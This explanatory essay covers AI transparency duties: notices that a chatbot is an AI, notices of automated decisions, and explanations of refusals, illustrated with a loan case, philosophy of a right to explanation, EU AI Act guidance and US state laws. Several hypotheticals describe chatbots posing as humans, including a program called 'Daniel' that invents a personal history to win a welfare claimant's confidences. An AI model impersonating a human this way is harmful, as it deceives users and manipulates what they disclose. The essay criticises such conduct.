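# Telling People That an AI Is Involved and Explaining What It Decided

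## What is the difference between "you are talking to an AI" and "here is why you were refused"?

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence use the word "transparency" for both the duty to tell people that an AI is involved and the duty to explain a decision about them, such as the refusal of a loan. The two duties often appear in the same paragraph. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a set of principles from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, puts both under the heading "transparency and explainability". Under it, governments ask organisations to make people aware when they interact with AI, to give information about the factors behind an output, and to give people harmed by an output what they need to challenge it. Only the request for factors includes the qualifier "where feasible and useful". Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising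 the OECD AI Principle 1.3* traces the heading to governments' separate worries that machines increasingly imitate human conversation and that people cannot see how machines reach decisions.

The duties also have separate histories. The duty to explain comes from US credit laws of the 1970s, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Calls for machines to identify themselves came mostly in the 2010s. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) proposed a law requiring this and imagined future phone calls that open with "You are about to interact with an AI bot."

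### One loan and three notices

Suppose Ruth, who lives in the United States, wants to borrow $12,000 to replace her car. On her bank's website, an automated chat assistant answers her questions about repayment periods and collects her income, employer, length of employment and rent for the application. The assistant has no influence on whether she gets the loan. When she submits the application, a separate scoring model combines her answers with her record at a credit bureau (a company that keeps people's borrowing histories) to produce a single score. Her score falls below the bank's cut-off, and the bank refuses the loan without any employee having read the application.

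Nine days later, Ruth receives a letter from the bank giving two reasons for the refusal. Her income is too low for the amount she asked for, and her credit record shows a default on an earlier loan. The income figure is correct, but the bureau's record of the loan is wrong, because Ruth repaid it in full and on time.

The bank can open the chat with an *AI-interaction notice*, a statement that the person is communicating with an AI system. Everyone who uses the chat sees it at the start, including people who only want to know when the branch closes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) offer sample wording for companies under the EU's AI Act, such as "You are interacting with an AI system" on a screen and "This is an AI-powered assistant" on the phone. Ruth now knows that no bank employee is typing the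 answers, so she might check what she read about early repayment before relying on it, or ask for a human. She learns nothing new about her loan, however the notice is worded, because the bank has not decided anything yet.

Further down the same screen, just above the "submit" button, the bank can place an *automated-decision notice*, which states that an automated system plays, or will play, a part in a decision about the person, without giving the reasons for the outcome. Everyone who applies gets it, including those who are approved, and normally before the decision. Ruth learns from it that a program will judge her application, but not what the program looks at or how it will assess her. People can easily confuse this notice with the AI-interaction notice, because both mention a machine, and with the letter, because both concern the loan. A Colorado law separates the notice from the explanation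 of a refusal. The legal blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor describes a notice before the decision, which a business can post publicly on its application portal, and a separate plain-language description that the business must give the consumer after a refusal.

The letter contains a *decision explanation*, which tells the person affected why a particular decision came out as it did. It can only be written after the decision and concerns one person's case, so the bank cannot write it once and show it to everybody. In practice it goes mostly to people who receive unfavourable decisions, although Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, argue that people should get explanations of favourable decisions too. In the United States a letter like Ruth's is an *adverse-action notice*, which the law requires after a refusal or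 worse terms. In a credit case it must give the *principal reasons*, the main factors behind the refusal. Ruth now knows that her income and a default counted against her. She also learns that a credit bureau holds a false record about her, which she could not have found out from the website.

Determining whether the reasons in such a letter are the ones the model really used is a separate, hard problem. A lender can also explain a refusal without telling the applicant that a model scored her. "Your income is too low for the amount you asked for" can be the reason whether a program or a loan officer applied the rule.

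### Four situations

The OECD's definition of an AI system covers programs that generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Ruth's chat assistant produces content and the scoring model produces a prediction. Either job can be done with or without AI, so AI may talk to the applicant, decide the application, do both or do neither. Deciding includes helping to decide, as when a loan officer signs off on whatever the score suggests.

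| What the AI does | Everyday example | Notices that fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks, does not decide | A shop's chatbot answers questions about delivery times | AI-interaction notice |
| Decides, never talks | A scoring model processes a loan form that the applicant filled in on paper | Automated-decision notice, decision explanation |
| Talks and decides | An assistant takes a refund claim in a chat and rejects it on the spot | All three |
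| Neither talks nor decides | A translation tool turns a web page into English | None of the three |

Ruth's bank uses one system that only talks to customers and another that only makes decisions. To Ruth they look like one service, and all three notices apply to her case even though no single program does both jobs. The confusion may most often arise because customers see a single website, although the bank's lawyers treat it as two systems with different duties.

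Some systems do not fit in just one row. The European Commission's examples include fraud-reporting hotlines where an AI questions callers, then categorizes and prioritizes their reports, and human investigators check the information before anyone acts. The AI clearly talks to people, but whether it also decides depends on how much the ranking matters, since a low-ranked report may wait a long time for an investigator. When a customer-service employee uses an AI tool to help with replies, the customer is still talking to a human, and the Commission does not count this as direct interaction with an AI. But the Commission does not accept the mere possibility that a human could step in as an excuse for leaving out the notice.

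The Commission lists spam filters among systems that do not interact with people, which seems right, and most of the time a filter decides nothing of consequence about anyone either. But if an employer uses the same filter on its inbox and it throws away job applications, the filter moves to the second row of the table, even though its code has not changed.

### Why one notice cannot stand in for another

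In a variation on Ruth's case, the bank puts a large, clear notice on the chat that she is talking to an AI, then sends her a letter with the single sentence "We are unable to offer you a loan." Ruth knows she talked to a machine, but she doesn't know that the bureau lists her as a defaulter, so the next bank may well refuse her too.

Now suppose the bank calls the assistant Emma, gives it a photograph and leaves out the notice, but sends the full letter. Ruth can dispute the false default that same afternoon, but she still believes that a woman called Emma took her application. She may have told Emma things she would not have told a machine, or trusted an answer because she thought it came from a trained employee.

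If she applies at a branch instead, a clerk enters her details into a computer and no AI talks to her, so there is nothing for an AI-interaction notice to disclose. The scoring model still refuses her, and she needs the letter as much as before. If a human loan officer refuses her without using a model, a lender in the United States still has to give reasons, because the duty arises from the refusal, whether a person or a model made the decision.

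European officials also treat the duties as legally independent. According to the Commission, meeting the AI Act's rules on AI-interaction notices does not "replace, limit or affect" duties elsewhere in the Act, and it leaves the information duties in data-protection law unchanged. For a *high-risk AI system*, which the Act defines as one used in listed sensitive areas such as credit, hiring or public benefits, people may also have to receive an automated-decision notice. The Commission says the two notices "concern different information" but can be given together. Ruth's bank could therefore write on one screen: "You are chatting with an AI. An automated system will also help to decide on your application." If the bank cut the second sentence to save space, it would leave out the automated-decision notice. Neither sentence gives a reason for the decision, so the bank would still have to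 write the letter explaining a refusal.

The Commission gives "Services on this website use AI" as an example of wording too vague even for an AI-interaction notice, because on a site with many functions it does not identify which ones use AI. A customer who reads it cannot tell whether she is chatting with a machine, whether a machine will judge her application, or whether only the bank's search box uses AI.

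### Getting the decision changed

*Recourse* is whatever a person can do to get a decision changed, whether by correcting the data, appealing, or changing their situation and reapplying. Ruth can use all three, because one of the reasons in the bank's letter is false and the other is true.

She can challenge the default by asking the credit bureau to correct its record and the bank to reconsider. This is an appeal, because she claims that the refusal was a mistake when the bank made it. There is no mistake to correct about her income, but she can find better-paid work, or ask for $7,000 instead of $12,000, and apply again. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish contesting, which aims to change a past decision, from improving one's prospects, which aims to change a future one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable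 AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the two by what the person believes about the decision. Someone who contests a refused loan believes she would have repaid it, while someone who sets out to qualify next time accepts that the bank judged her correctly and tries to change both the decision and the fact behind it.

Both papers use "recourse" only for reapplying and call the other route contestability, as is common among computer scientists. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) is narrower still, defining recourse as the ability "to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model". *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) uses the word for both routes. That sense is more useful for someone in Ruth's position, who does not know which route she needs when she opens the letter.

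They also drafted a letter that takes this into account. In it, the lender lists the changes to the applicant's profile that would have produced a favourable outcome. If the applicant believes her profile should already look like that, she can appeal to a named contact. Otherwise she has until a given date to make the changes and try again. This design is attractive because the lender doesn't need to know whether its data are right. Ruth would read "no defaults on record" in the list, see that this should already describe her, and call the contact.

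The two routes also call for different information. To appeal, Ruth needs to know what the bank believed about her, and the word "default" is enough. To reapply, she needs to know how far she fell short, and "income too low" does not give her a figure. A *counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change, would supply one. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. But if the bank had sent Ruth only such an explanation about her income, she would have looked for a better job and never learned of the false default. Huang and Grote argue more generally that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in data.

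Even a precise figure doesn't tell an applicant how to reach it. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a software engineer whose mortgage application a bank has refused. It distinguishes between asking what profile would have got her the loan and asking what actions would have led her to that profile. The bank can answer the first question from its model alone, but the second depends on how changing one part of her life would affect the others. If Ruth changes employers to raise her income, her time in the job, which the chat assistant also asked about, starts again from zero, and her score could go down.

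Sometimes nothing an applicant does will change the decision. A model can rely on a feature that nobody can alter, such as being over fifty. A bank can also change its model while the applicant is still working on her finances. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who retakes courses for a year to reach the grade cut-off for a degree programme, but the university has since raised it. The 2018 definition assumes a fixed model, so it leaves out this possibility. Ruth faces the same risk with her income but, at least in principle, not with the default, because there she is asking the bank to apply the rule it had on that Monday to the correct facts.

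## What does each notice protect?

### Knowing that the other party is a machine

Mistaking a machine for a person can harm people in several ways. When Walsh proposed his law, he worried that an AI could impersonate someone we trust and trick us into doing its bidding, that we could credit it with human abilities it lacks, and that we could grow attached to it or even fall in love. The European Commission gives similar reasons for the EU's rule. It wants people to make informed decisions about what an AI system tells them and to trust the system only as much as it deserves, and it hopes the AI Act's transparency rules will reduce impersonation, manipulation and fraud.

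Trust is the easiest of these to see in Ruth's case. She asks the bank's assistant whether she can repay early without a fee. An employee who isn't sure will often say so, or ask a colleague. A chat assistant may make up a fee schedule and present it in the same tone as a correct one, so Ruth should look for the answer in the loan contract. But knowing which mistakes to expect from a machine can also justify more trust. In several of Walsh's examples, which come from driving, the machine is the safer party. A motorist who knows that the car ahead drives itself can expect it to stop when the light changes, and doesn't have to leave a larger gap in fog, because the car's radar can detect whether the road is clear.

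People also choose whom to confide in. Some would tell a machine about a debt that they would hide from a clerk, and others would do the reverse. Walsh mentions the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chat program ELIZA in the 1960s. She asked to talk to it in private. Weizenbaum later wrote that she had watched him work on the program for months, so a notice would have told her nothing new. Walsh himself once made the opposite mistake of taking a person for software. He guessed that a supermarket's self-service checkout recognised fruit automatically, until a friend pointed out the CCTV display behind him, where a human operator was identifying the fruit. Someone who confides in what she takes for software while an employee reads along has much the same complaint as someone who confides in "Emma", but neither Walsh's law nor the EU's rule on AI-interaction notices would help her.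 Such a notice also leaves out who will read the transcript afterwards, which may matter more to her than who typed the replies.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is also meant to protect them from manipulation. One program can flatter or hurry thousands of customers at once, and a customer who knows that a plea comes from a program can refuse it without hurting anyone's feelings. Whether customers do become more guarded has to be tested by experiment. It may help them more to know whose interests the program serves. The Commission wants AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as bookings or negotiations, to disclose whom they act for as well as that they are AI. Someone haggling over a used car, for example, needs to know that the friendly assistant works for the dealer. A notice does not excuse manipulation. The Commission points out that a system can carry the required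 notice and still be illegal, as with emotion-recognition software in a workplace.

### When the label seems to do no work

A notice seems pointless when it is already obvious that people are dealing with an AI. EU law does not require one in that case, though the Commission wants there to be almost no doubt before a company relies on this exception. The harder case is an AI that does the job as well as a person. If the assistant correctly answers Ruth's question about early repayment, why should she care whether a person or a machine wrote the answer?

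Sometimes a person should care that she is dealing with a machine because the machine is good. Walsh notes that most online poker sites ban bots, which never tire and can calculate the odds, and he suspects that most players would want to know if they faced one. That reason doesn't apply to Ruth, who isn't competing with the bank's assistant. For ordinary questions and answers, the argument from trust gets weaker as the answers improve. Walsh more or less accepted this. He named his proposal after a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag, and which Parliament withdrew three decades later. He thought society might repeal its AI version too, once the machines had become normal. The Commission thinks the spread of AI makes the notice more necessary, because people know that chatbots exist and still find it increasingly hard to tell whether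 they are talking to one. Walsh and the Commission could both be right, because familiarity teaches people what sort of mistakes a chatbot makes, but that knowledge doesn't help someone who thinks she is talking to a clerk. *The Human-or-Machine Matter* (Harel and Marron, 2023) separates the everyday question of whether one is dealing with a machine from the older question of whether a machine can count as intelligent, and a person can need an answer to the first without having any view on the second.

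The better reply to the objection does not depend on trust. Suppose a widower writes every evening for six months to "Helen" at a bereavement charity. The replies are kind and sensible, he feels better, and the charity keeps his messages confidential. Then he learns that Helen is a program. The only loss he can name is his peace of mind, and he would have kept that if he had never found out. Many people would still say that the charity wronged him. Kantian philosophers explain this by saying that the charity got him to act on a false belief it had given him, about something he would have wanted to decide for himself, so he never agreed to what he got. His complaint is not about the quality of the replies, so better technology will not remove it.

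Someone who thinks every wrong requires a loss will reject this and compare Helen to a placebo. Walsh concedes that robots pretending to be human might make better companions for the elderly. Consent seems to me the right test, because the widower, unlike a reader of interactive fiction, has not agreed to the pretence. But that won't persuade people who care only about how his life went.

The deception argument also applies more clearly to a program called "Helen" than to one that doesn't say what it is. A charity that calls its program "automated helper" creates no false belief. So the argument strongly supports a ban on posing as human, but it supports a duty to announce the machine only if people would otherwise tend to assume they are talking to a human. The Commission thinks people do tend to assume this in online conversations today. Evading a direct question is closer to posing as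 human. When Walsh asked Apple's assistant Siri in 2015 whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status. The Commission's guidelines require a system to disclose what it is whenever someone asks.

### Why people want reasons

In the United States, the demand for reasons has long been directed at the state. The constitutional guarantee of due process requires government agencies to give people notice and a chance to respond. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that automation was undermining these protections. Claimants can't prepare for a hearing if the notice doesn't tell them what they must answer, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. Programmers also alter rules when they turn them into code, so an agency may judge claimants under a rule that no legislature adopted and no court can read.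 In *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), Citron and Ryan Calo described benefit systems that cut people off without explanation and kept no audit trail that anyone could use to find the reason later.

Due process binds governments, and Ruth's bank is a private company. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) proposes extending the basic safeguards of due process to private scoring by letting people challenge decisions based on their scores and letting regulators test the scoring systems.

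Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help a person understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change for a better result. The last two aims correspond to Ruth's two kinds of recourse. Understanding is a separate aim, because she might want to know why the bank refused her even if she could do nothing about it.

Whether these aims amount to a right is a question for moral philosophy. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs partly because of a proprietary scoring model that nobody could explain to them. She takes her test for a right from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon: a limit on what decision-makers may do counts as a right if it protects a weighty interest under threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes a tolerable burden. The interest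 here is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to find one's way through their rules. It covers having a say in the rules, getting mistakes corrected, and planning ahead to qualify. It becomes weighty in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid. Few people can do without courts, employers and credit, though they can easily avoid a shop with strange refund rules.

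Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers owe people the general rules, the reasons for them, and facts about what tends to help people meet those rules, but not a reconstruction of each decision. Her example is an Australian government algorithm that spread a welfare claimant's yearly income evenly across fortnights and issued debt notices to people who then seemed to have earned too much for their benefits. Seasonal workers, who earn a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others, received false debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without an explanation of their own case.

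That worked because the mistake was in the rule, and every worker knew what she had earned and when. Ruth's bank has a reasonable rule about defaults, but its record that she defaulted is false. If it published the rule, she would conclude that she met it and still not know why the bank had refused her. Vredenburgh allows that lenders owe more personal explanations in societies where people's opportunities depend heavily on credit. Ruth's case is a good reason to take that concession seriously.

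A stated reason can also be too vague to use. When an Indiana pilot programme automated welfare applications, people were refused for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ask which document or signature was missing. Vredenburgh would therefore give people free experts and advocates. Pamuk is warier of expertise. In *Beyond Transparency*, she argues that counterfactual explanations and transparency promise to empower individuals but create troubling dependence among the public, AI experts and officials. She wants explanations that help the public scrutinise power.

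### Discrimination, audits and accuracy

Requiring lenders to give reasons was also supposed to expose discrimination. A US Senate report of 1976 predicted that lenders would hesitate to discriminate if they knew they had to explain their decisions. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) finds that this catches only the crudest cases. A lender who refuses people because of their race now has to lie about it in writing, but one who relies on a feature that closely tracks race can name that feature truthfully. An applicant also sees only her own letter, so she can't tell how often the lender refuses people of other groups.

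The deeper worry for Selbst and Barocas is that an explanation can be true and still impossible to judge. The law professor Paul Ohm imagined marketers using the fruit we eat for breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to us. Suppose a bank's model used breakfast fruit to predict default, and the bank wrote to Ruth that it had refused her because she eats bananas. The letter would be specific and accurate, and she could act on it, but she still couldn't tell whether the bank had treated her fairly. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built a model, including the options they considered and rejected, so that others can judge whether its rules are sound.

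Human deciders are often no better at explaining themselves. A loan officer may not know why an application felt wrong. Selbst and Barocas also quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on studies in which human judges did worse than a formula even when they could see its score. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, object that defenders of the right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar areas of policy. Vredenburgh has an answer, since her right also covers opaque bureaucracies and doesn't require anyone to report their inner motives. She separates the reasons that moved a decider from the reasons that support the decision, and a loan officer who can't recall what moved her can still state the supporting reasons. *Justifiability and AI* relies on the same distinction, and treats explanations of a model's mechanism as neither necessary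 nor desirable for ethical decisions. But a reason that supports a decision need not be the one that produced it. If the officer justifies Ruth's refusal by her income when the default was the deciding factor, Ruth will never find the error.

Karlan and Kugelberg argue that a right to explanation is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what its defenders want. Outside checks could provide much of what those defenders want. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, de Laat (2017) proposes opening algorithms fully to oversight bodies but normally not to the public, partly because people could game them. Accuracy also matters to fairness. In the two citizens' juries behind *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, jurors judged the more accurate system fairer for health care and recruitment, but for criminal justice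 they preferred the one that provided explanations.

Vredenburgh argues against relying on evidence from outside with the story of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. All the applications included a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination because Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants with the same limited evidence would not have known they had anything to complain about.

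Audits and explanations catch different mistakes. An auditor can compare thousands of refusals and find a pattern that no single letter could show. But an auditor who checks the bank's model against the credit bureau's files will find that it handled Ruth's application correctly, because her file lists a default. Ruth knows she repaid the loan, but she can't correct the record until the bank tells her about the default. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how often files are wrong in ways that only the person concerned would notice, and records of disputes and appeals are better evidence of that than philosophical argument.

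Companies also argue that disclosure reveals trade secrets and helps people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, respond that these objections can also shield decision-makers who put their own interests first. They would base the duty to disclose on the quality of the decisions.

*What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that using an opaque system can wrong people when the decision is made, before anyone writes them a letter. Decision-makers owe the people they judge "duties of consideration", which concern both what the decision-makers believe and what they do, and using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. On this view, if nobody at the bank had grounds for thinking that the model weighed the right things about Ruth, good results on average would not settle whether the bank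 wronged her, and a well-written letter might not either. The widower's complaint was similar, because he could object to how the charity had treated him without pointing to a loss.

### Something to ask about

Selbst and Barocas distinguish keeping a model's existence secret from keeping its workings secret. An automated-decision notice ends only the first kind of secrecy. As early as 1973, a US government committee wrote a code of fair information practices that ruled out systems of personal records "whose very existence is secret", and the code became the basis of most privacy law. Many consumers still don't know about the scores that companies keep on them, often because the firms doing the scoring sell to other businesses.

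Ruth gains little from this notice. Her lender has to send reasons whether or not she knows a model scored her, though she might use the notice to look for a bank whose staff read applications. Behm would have gained more. No employer sent him reasons, and he found out about his score because a friend happened to tell him. Where a company or a law gives reasons only on request, people first need to know there is something to request. As Vredenburgh remarks, an appeals process is inert if people do not know whether they should appeal. The notice is much less useful if nobody has to answer the question it prompts. It also usually comes before the decision, so it can't alert people to mistakes in their cases.

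### What one heading blurs

Like the OECD, the Biden White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) puts separate duties under one heading, "Notice and Explanation". But the notice there mainly tells people that an automated system is in use where it could affect their rights, opportunities or access to important services, which is closer to an automated-decision notice. So a company that says it follows both documents on transparency may have labelled its chatbot, disclosed its scoring model or explained its refusals, and a customer can't tell which.

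Calling both duties transparency also hides a difference in cost. A company can look transparent by adding a label, which costs much less than giving separate reasons for each refusal. The duties can fall on different companies as well. The firm that builds a chatbot can add the label but doesn't know why a bank that uses the chatbot refused Ruth.

### Two cases

Martin picks fruit in summer and claims food assistance in winter. The agency's website opens its chat with "You are chatting with an AI". He understands this and keeps copies of everything he sends, because he doesn't assume that a caseworker has read it. The agency's software then makes the Australian mistake of spreading his summer wages over the whole year, and the agency sends him a letter saying he no longer qualifies. Nobody has deceived him, but he can't see that the agency counted income for January, so he doesn't know that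 his payslips would prove it wrong. To put this right, the agency has to recalculate his income, pay him what he missed and tell him how it got the figure.

Suppose the same mistake stops Martin's payments, but a program phones to explain, posing as a caseworker called Daniel. It has a human-sounding voice and an invented past on a farm. It describes the averaging, names the months and lists the payslips to send, and two weeks later the payments resume. Martin has had reasons for the decision, an appeal and even something like Vredenburgh's free expert. She accepts AI systems in that role for some decisions, though she sees a stronger case for human experts in welfare.

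Martin can still object even though the decision is now correct. He told Daniel, the agency's program, about his drinking because it claimed to have had the same trouble. If it had told him just as sympathetically that appeals seldom work, he might have dropped a good claim because he trusted a man who didn't exist. Recalculating his income doesn't address any of this. The agency can tell him that Daniel was a program, delete what he said about his drinking, and stop giving its software an invented personal history.

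## When must a company say that its chatbot is an AI?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required *providers*, the companies or public bodies that develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service, to design the system so that people know they are interacting with an AI. A program that phones welfare claimants and poses as a caseworker called Daniel would therefore be illegal in the EU. The rule applied immediately to chatbots already in use on that date. A provider that breaks it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authorities.

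Article 50(1) is two sentences long, and companies get the detail from guidelines that the European Commission published on 20 July 2026. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved only the content. The guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, which was to follow once all the translations were ready. A Commission web page last updated on 5 November 2026 describes them as adopted and offers them in every official EU language except Romanian, 23 of the 24. It gives no separate date for formal adoption, which had probably happened by early November. The exact date matters little, because Article 50(1) has applied since August regardless and the guidelines are not binding even after adoption. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

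The provider may be a different company from the one whose website the customer is visiting. If a bank buys a finished chatbot from a software firm and uses it unchanged under the firm's name, the firm is the provider and the bank is the *deployer*, the body that uses the system. If the bank builds an assistant itself, or pays someone to build one, and runs it under its own brand, the bank is the provider. The bank also becomes the provider if it retrains another firm's system and launches the result under its own name.

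### Which systems need a notice

The duty to disclose applies only if a system meets all four of the European Commission's conditions. It must be an AI system, its provider must intend it to interact, the interaction must be direct, and the interaction must be with natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies.

The duty does not cover simple automation, because it is not AI as the Act defines it. The Commission's examples are out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies. A bank could therefore give a keyword bot a woman's name and photograph without having to notify users that they are interacting with an AI, although EU consumer law on misleading practices might still apply.

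Interaction means a two-way exchange. One question and one reply are enough, and the system may start the conversation, as Daniel did. A gate that opens when it recognises a face only takes in data, so it needs no notice. The boundary is less clear for tools that answer a single request. The Commission excludes single-turn route planners, translation tools and virtual fitting rooms, presumably because using them isn't like having a conversation. It also excludes search tools that merely retrieve information, which suggests that a search tool that writes its own answer needs the notice.

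Companies that mix staff and software will argue most about the word "directly". A reply that an employee drafts with AI, checks and sends needs no notice. If a service mixes AI replies with human ones, the Commission wants a notice on the AI replies unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them, but it doesn't define a proper review. Someone who approves forty drafts an hour without looking at the customers' earlier messages may not meet the standard. Under a related rule on AI-written articles about public affairs, the Commission doesn't count a superficial grammar check as human review, and an authority might well treat chat replies the same way.

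The scoring model that refused Ruth's loan does not interact with her, so it would need no AI-interaction notice under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act. The Commission's list of systems outside the duty includes "backend decision-support systems" whose output a user can see but not respond to. The lender's duties to applicants come chiefly from Articles 26(11) and 86 of the same Act and from data-protection law. The Article 26(11) notice about high-risk systems can appear on the same screen as an AI-interaction notice. The data-protection duties, in the Commission's view, serve a different objective.

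Consumer law may also require disclosure. Sellers must tell customers the essential characteristics of a service before they sign up. For a paid subscription to a chatbot or virtual coach, the use of AI may be one of those characteristics, even when it is so obvious that Article 50(1) would not require a notice.

### When the AI is obvious

Article 50(1) makes an exception where the AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The phrase comes from EU consumer law, where it describes the average consumer. A provider that relies on the exception has to work out who is likely to use the system, including people the provider did not intend to reach, and then show what an average member of that audience would notice. Visible mechanical parts or a robotic voice make the AI more obvious, and a profile picture of a human makes it less so.

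The Commission accepts the exception for a coding assistant available only to professional developers, a diagnostic tool for trained health staff, and computer-controlled characters in a single-player game, but not for help-desk chatbots or a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal. A provider can't rely on the exception if the general public can use its system and that public includes children, elderly people or people with cognitive disabilities, who would find it less obvious that the system is an AI. A chatbot on an ordinary shop's website will therefore nearly always need a notice, and may need one even if its icon is a cartoon robot.

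This strictness protects the people a chatbot would most easily fool, but it also means many customers will read notices telling them what they already know. The Commission itself worries that this may make them pay less attention.

The Act's other exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent. A police chatbot that lets the public report crimes still has to carry the notice.

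### What the notice must make clear

The Commission rejects "This system uses LLMs" as a notice because it describes a technology without explaining what it does for the user or that the other party is artificial. Many people don't know that LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind most chatbots. Those who do still can't tell from the sentence whether a machine writes the replies, because it would also be true of a website where software sorts the messages and employees answer them. The word "assistant" on its own fails too, since it is also a human job title.

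Terms and conditions can repeat the notice that a chatbot is an AI but can't replace it. People must get the information no later than the start of the first interaction, in a form they can notice and tell apart from everything around it, and the Commission observes that users often don't read terms of use. A watermark that only software can detect is also insufficient, because people can't notice it. On the phone, a distinctive tone may help blind callers recognise an AI, but the provider still has to tell them in words that they are talking to one.

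In most cases one prominent notice before the conversation is likely to be enough. The Commission expects reminders where the risk is greater, for example when the user is a child, when the conversation turns to emotional distress, when people may grow attached to a companion chatbot, or when the system handles complaints or gives financial, legal or health advice. If Ruth's bank were subject to EU law, an assistant that told her the branch's opening hours would need one notice. If it then advised her on whether she could afford the loan, it would probably need to remind her that it was an AI.

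The guidelines set no interval for these reminders. The Commission warns of "banner blindness", or habituation, in which people pay less attention to a notice the more often they see it. It wants providers to fit the notice to the setting so that users neither miss it nor learn to ignore it. Its most practical suggestion is to tie reminders to events. On a long phone call, a provider might repeat the notice after an interruption or when the system switches roles. The provider must also make sure the system discloses that it is an AI whenever the conversation suggests that the person has become confused about who they are talking to. Experiments are needed to measure how well reminders work, but a reminder given when someone is confused at least tells them something they need to know.

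### Agents that act for someone else

If Ruth tells an AI agent to phone six dealers and haggle over a used car, then under the guidelines each salesperson who answers should learn that the caller is an AI and that it is calling on Ruth's behalf. Often the provider can't know in advance whether an agent will reach a human, since an email address may belong to a person or to another program. In that case the provider has to instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person. The agent should also make clear to Ruth that it is an AI at each new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks her to authorise a payment, including when it is relying on what other AI agents have produced.

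Article 50(1) mentions only that people should know they are interacting with an AI. The Commission reads it as also requiring the agent to name the person behind it, because people should be accountable when they delegate authority to a machine, but a court could decide that this goes beyond the text. Human agents can often negotiate without naming their client, so this reading is stricter for software than for people. It would stop a company from using large numbers of anonymous AI callers to hide its identity, but it would also require the agent of a private buyer like Ruth to give a dealer her name, which she may have good reasons to withhold.

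### The American states

The United States has left the matter mostly to the states, which have chosen very different triggers. These are among the laws now in force:

| Law | Systems it covers | What triggers the notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's bot law (2019) | Online bots that sell things or try to influence votes | Intent to mislead people about the bot's artificial identity |
| Utah's AI disclosure law (2024, narrowed in 2025) | Generative AI in dealings with consumers | Usually, a clear question from the customer |
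| Maine's chatbot law (2025) | Chatbots in trade | A risk of misleading a reasonable consumer |
| New York's companion law (2025) | AI companions | Any conversation, at its start and every three hours while it continues |
| California's SB 243 (2026) | Companion chatbots | A reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, or the user is a known minor |

California's bot law is the hardest of these to break. A company breaks it only if it intends to mislead people about the bot's identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages, so as to sell them something or sway their vote. Ruth's bank could call its assistant Emma and show a photograph of a smiling woman. If everything Emma told customers about loans was true, it would be hard to prove that the bank had these intentions.

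Maine's law would require the bank to give a clear notice, whatever its intentions, because the name and photograph could lead a reasonable consumer to believe that Emma is human. In Utah the bank would normally have to disclose the AI only if Ruth clearly asked. Doctors and others in licensed occupations there must disclose it without being asked in high-risk conversations, such as when patients rely on AI for personal medical advice. A separate Utah law requires mental-health chatbots to give a notice before the first use, after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks.

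New York's law and California's SB 243 cover companion chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* counts them among the first few laws to do so, and SB 243 as the first with protections tailored to minors. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243 as enacted, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so Emma needs no notice. "Helen", the widower's bereavement program, would almost certainly count as a companion, and since he took it for a woman, the charity would owe him a clear and conspicuous notice.

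If the charity had called the program "automated helper", a reasonable adult might not have been misled, and SB 243 would then require no notice for him. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI, even if nobody could mistake it for a human. The operator must also remind the minor at least every three hours of continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

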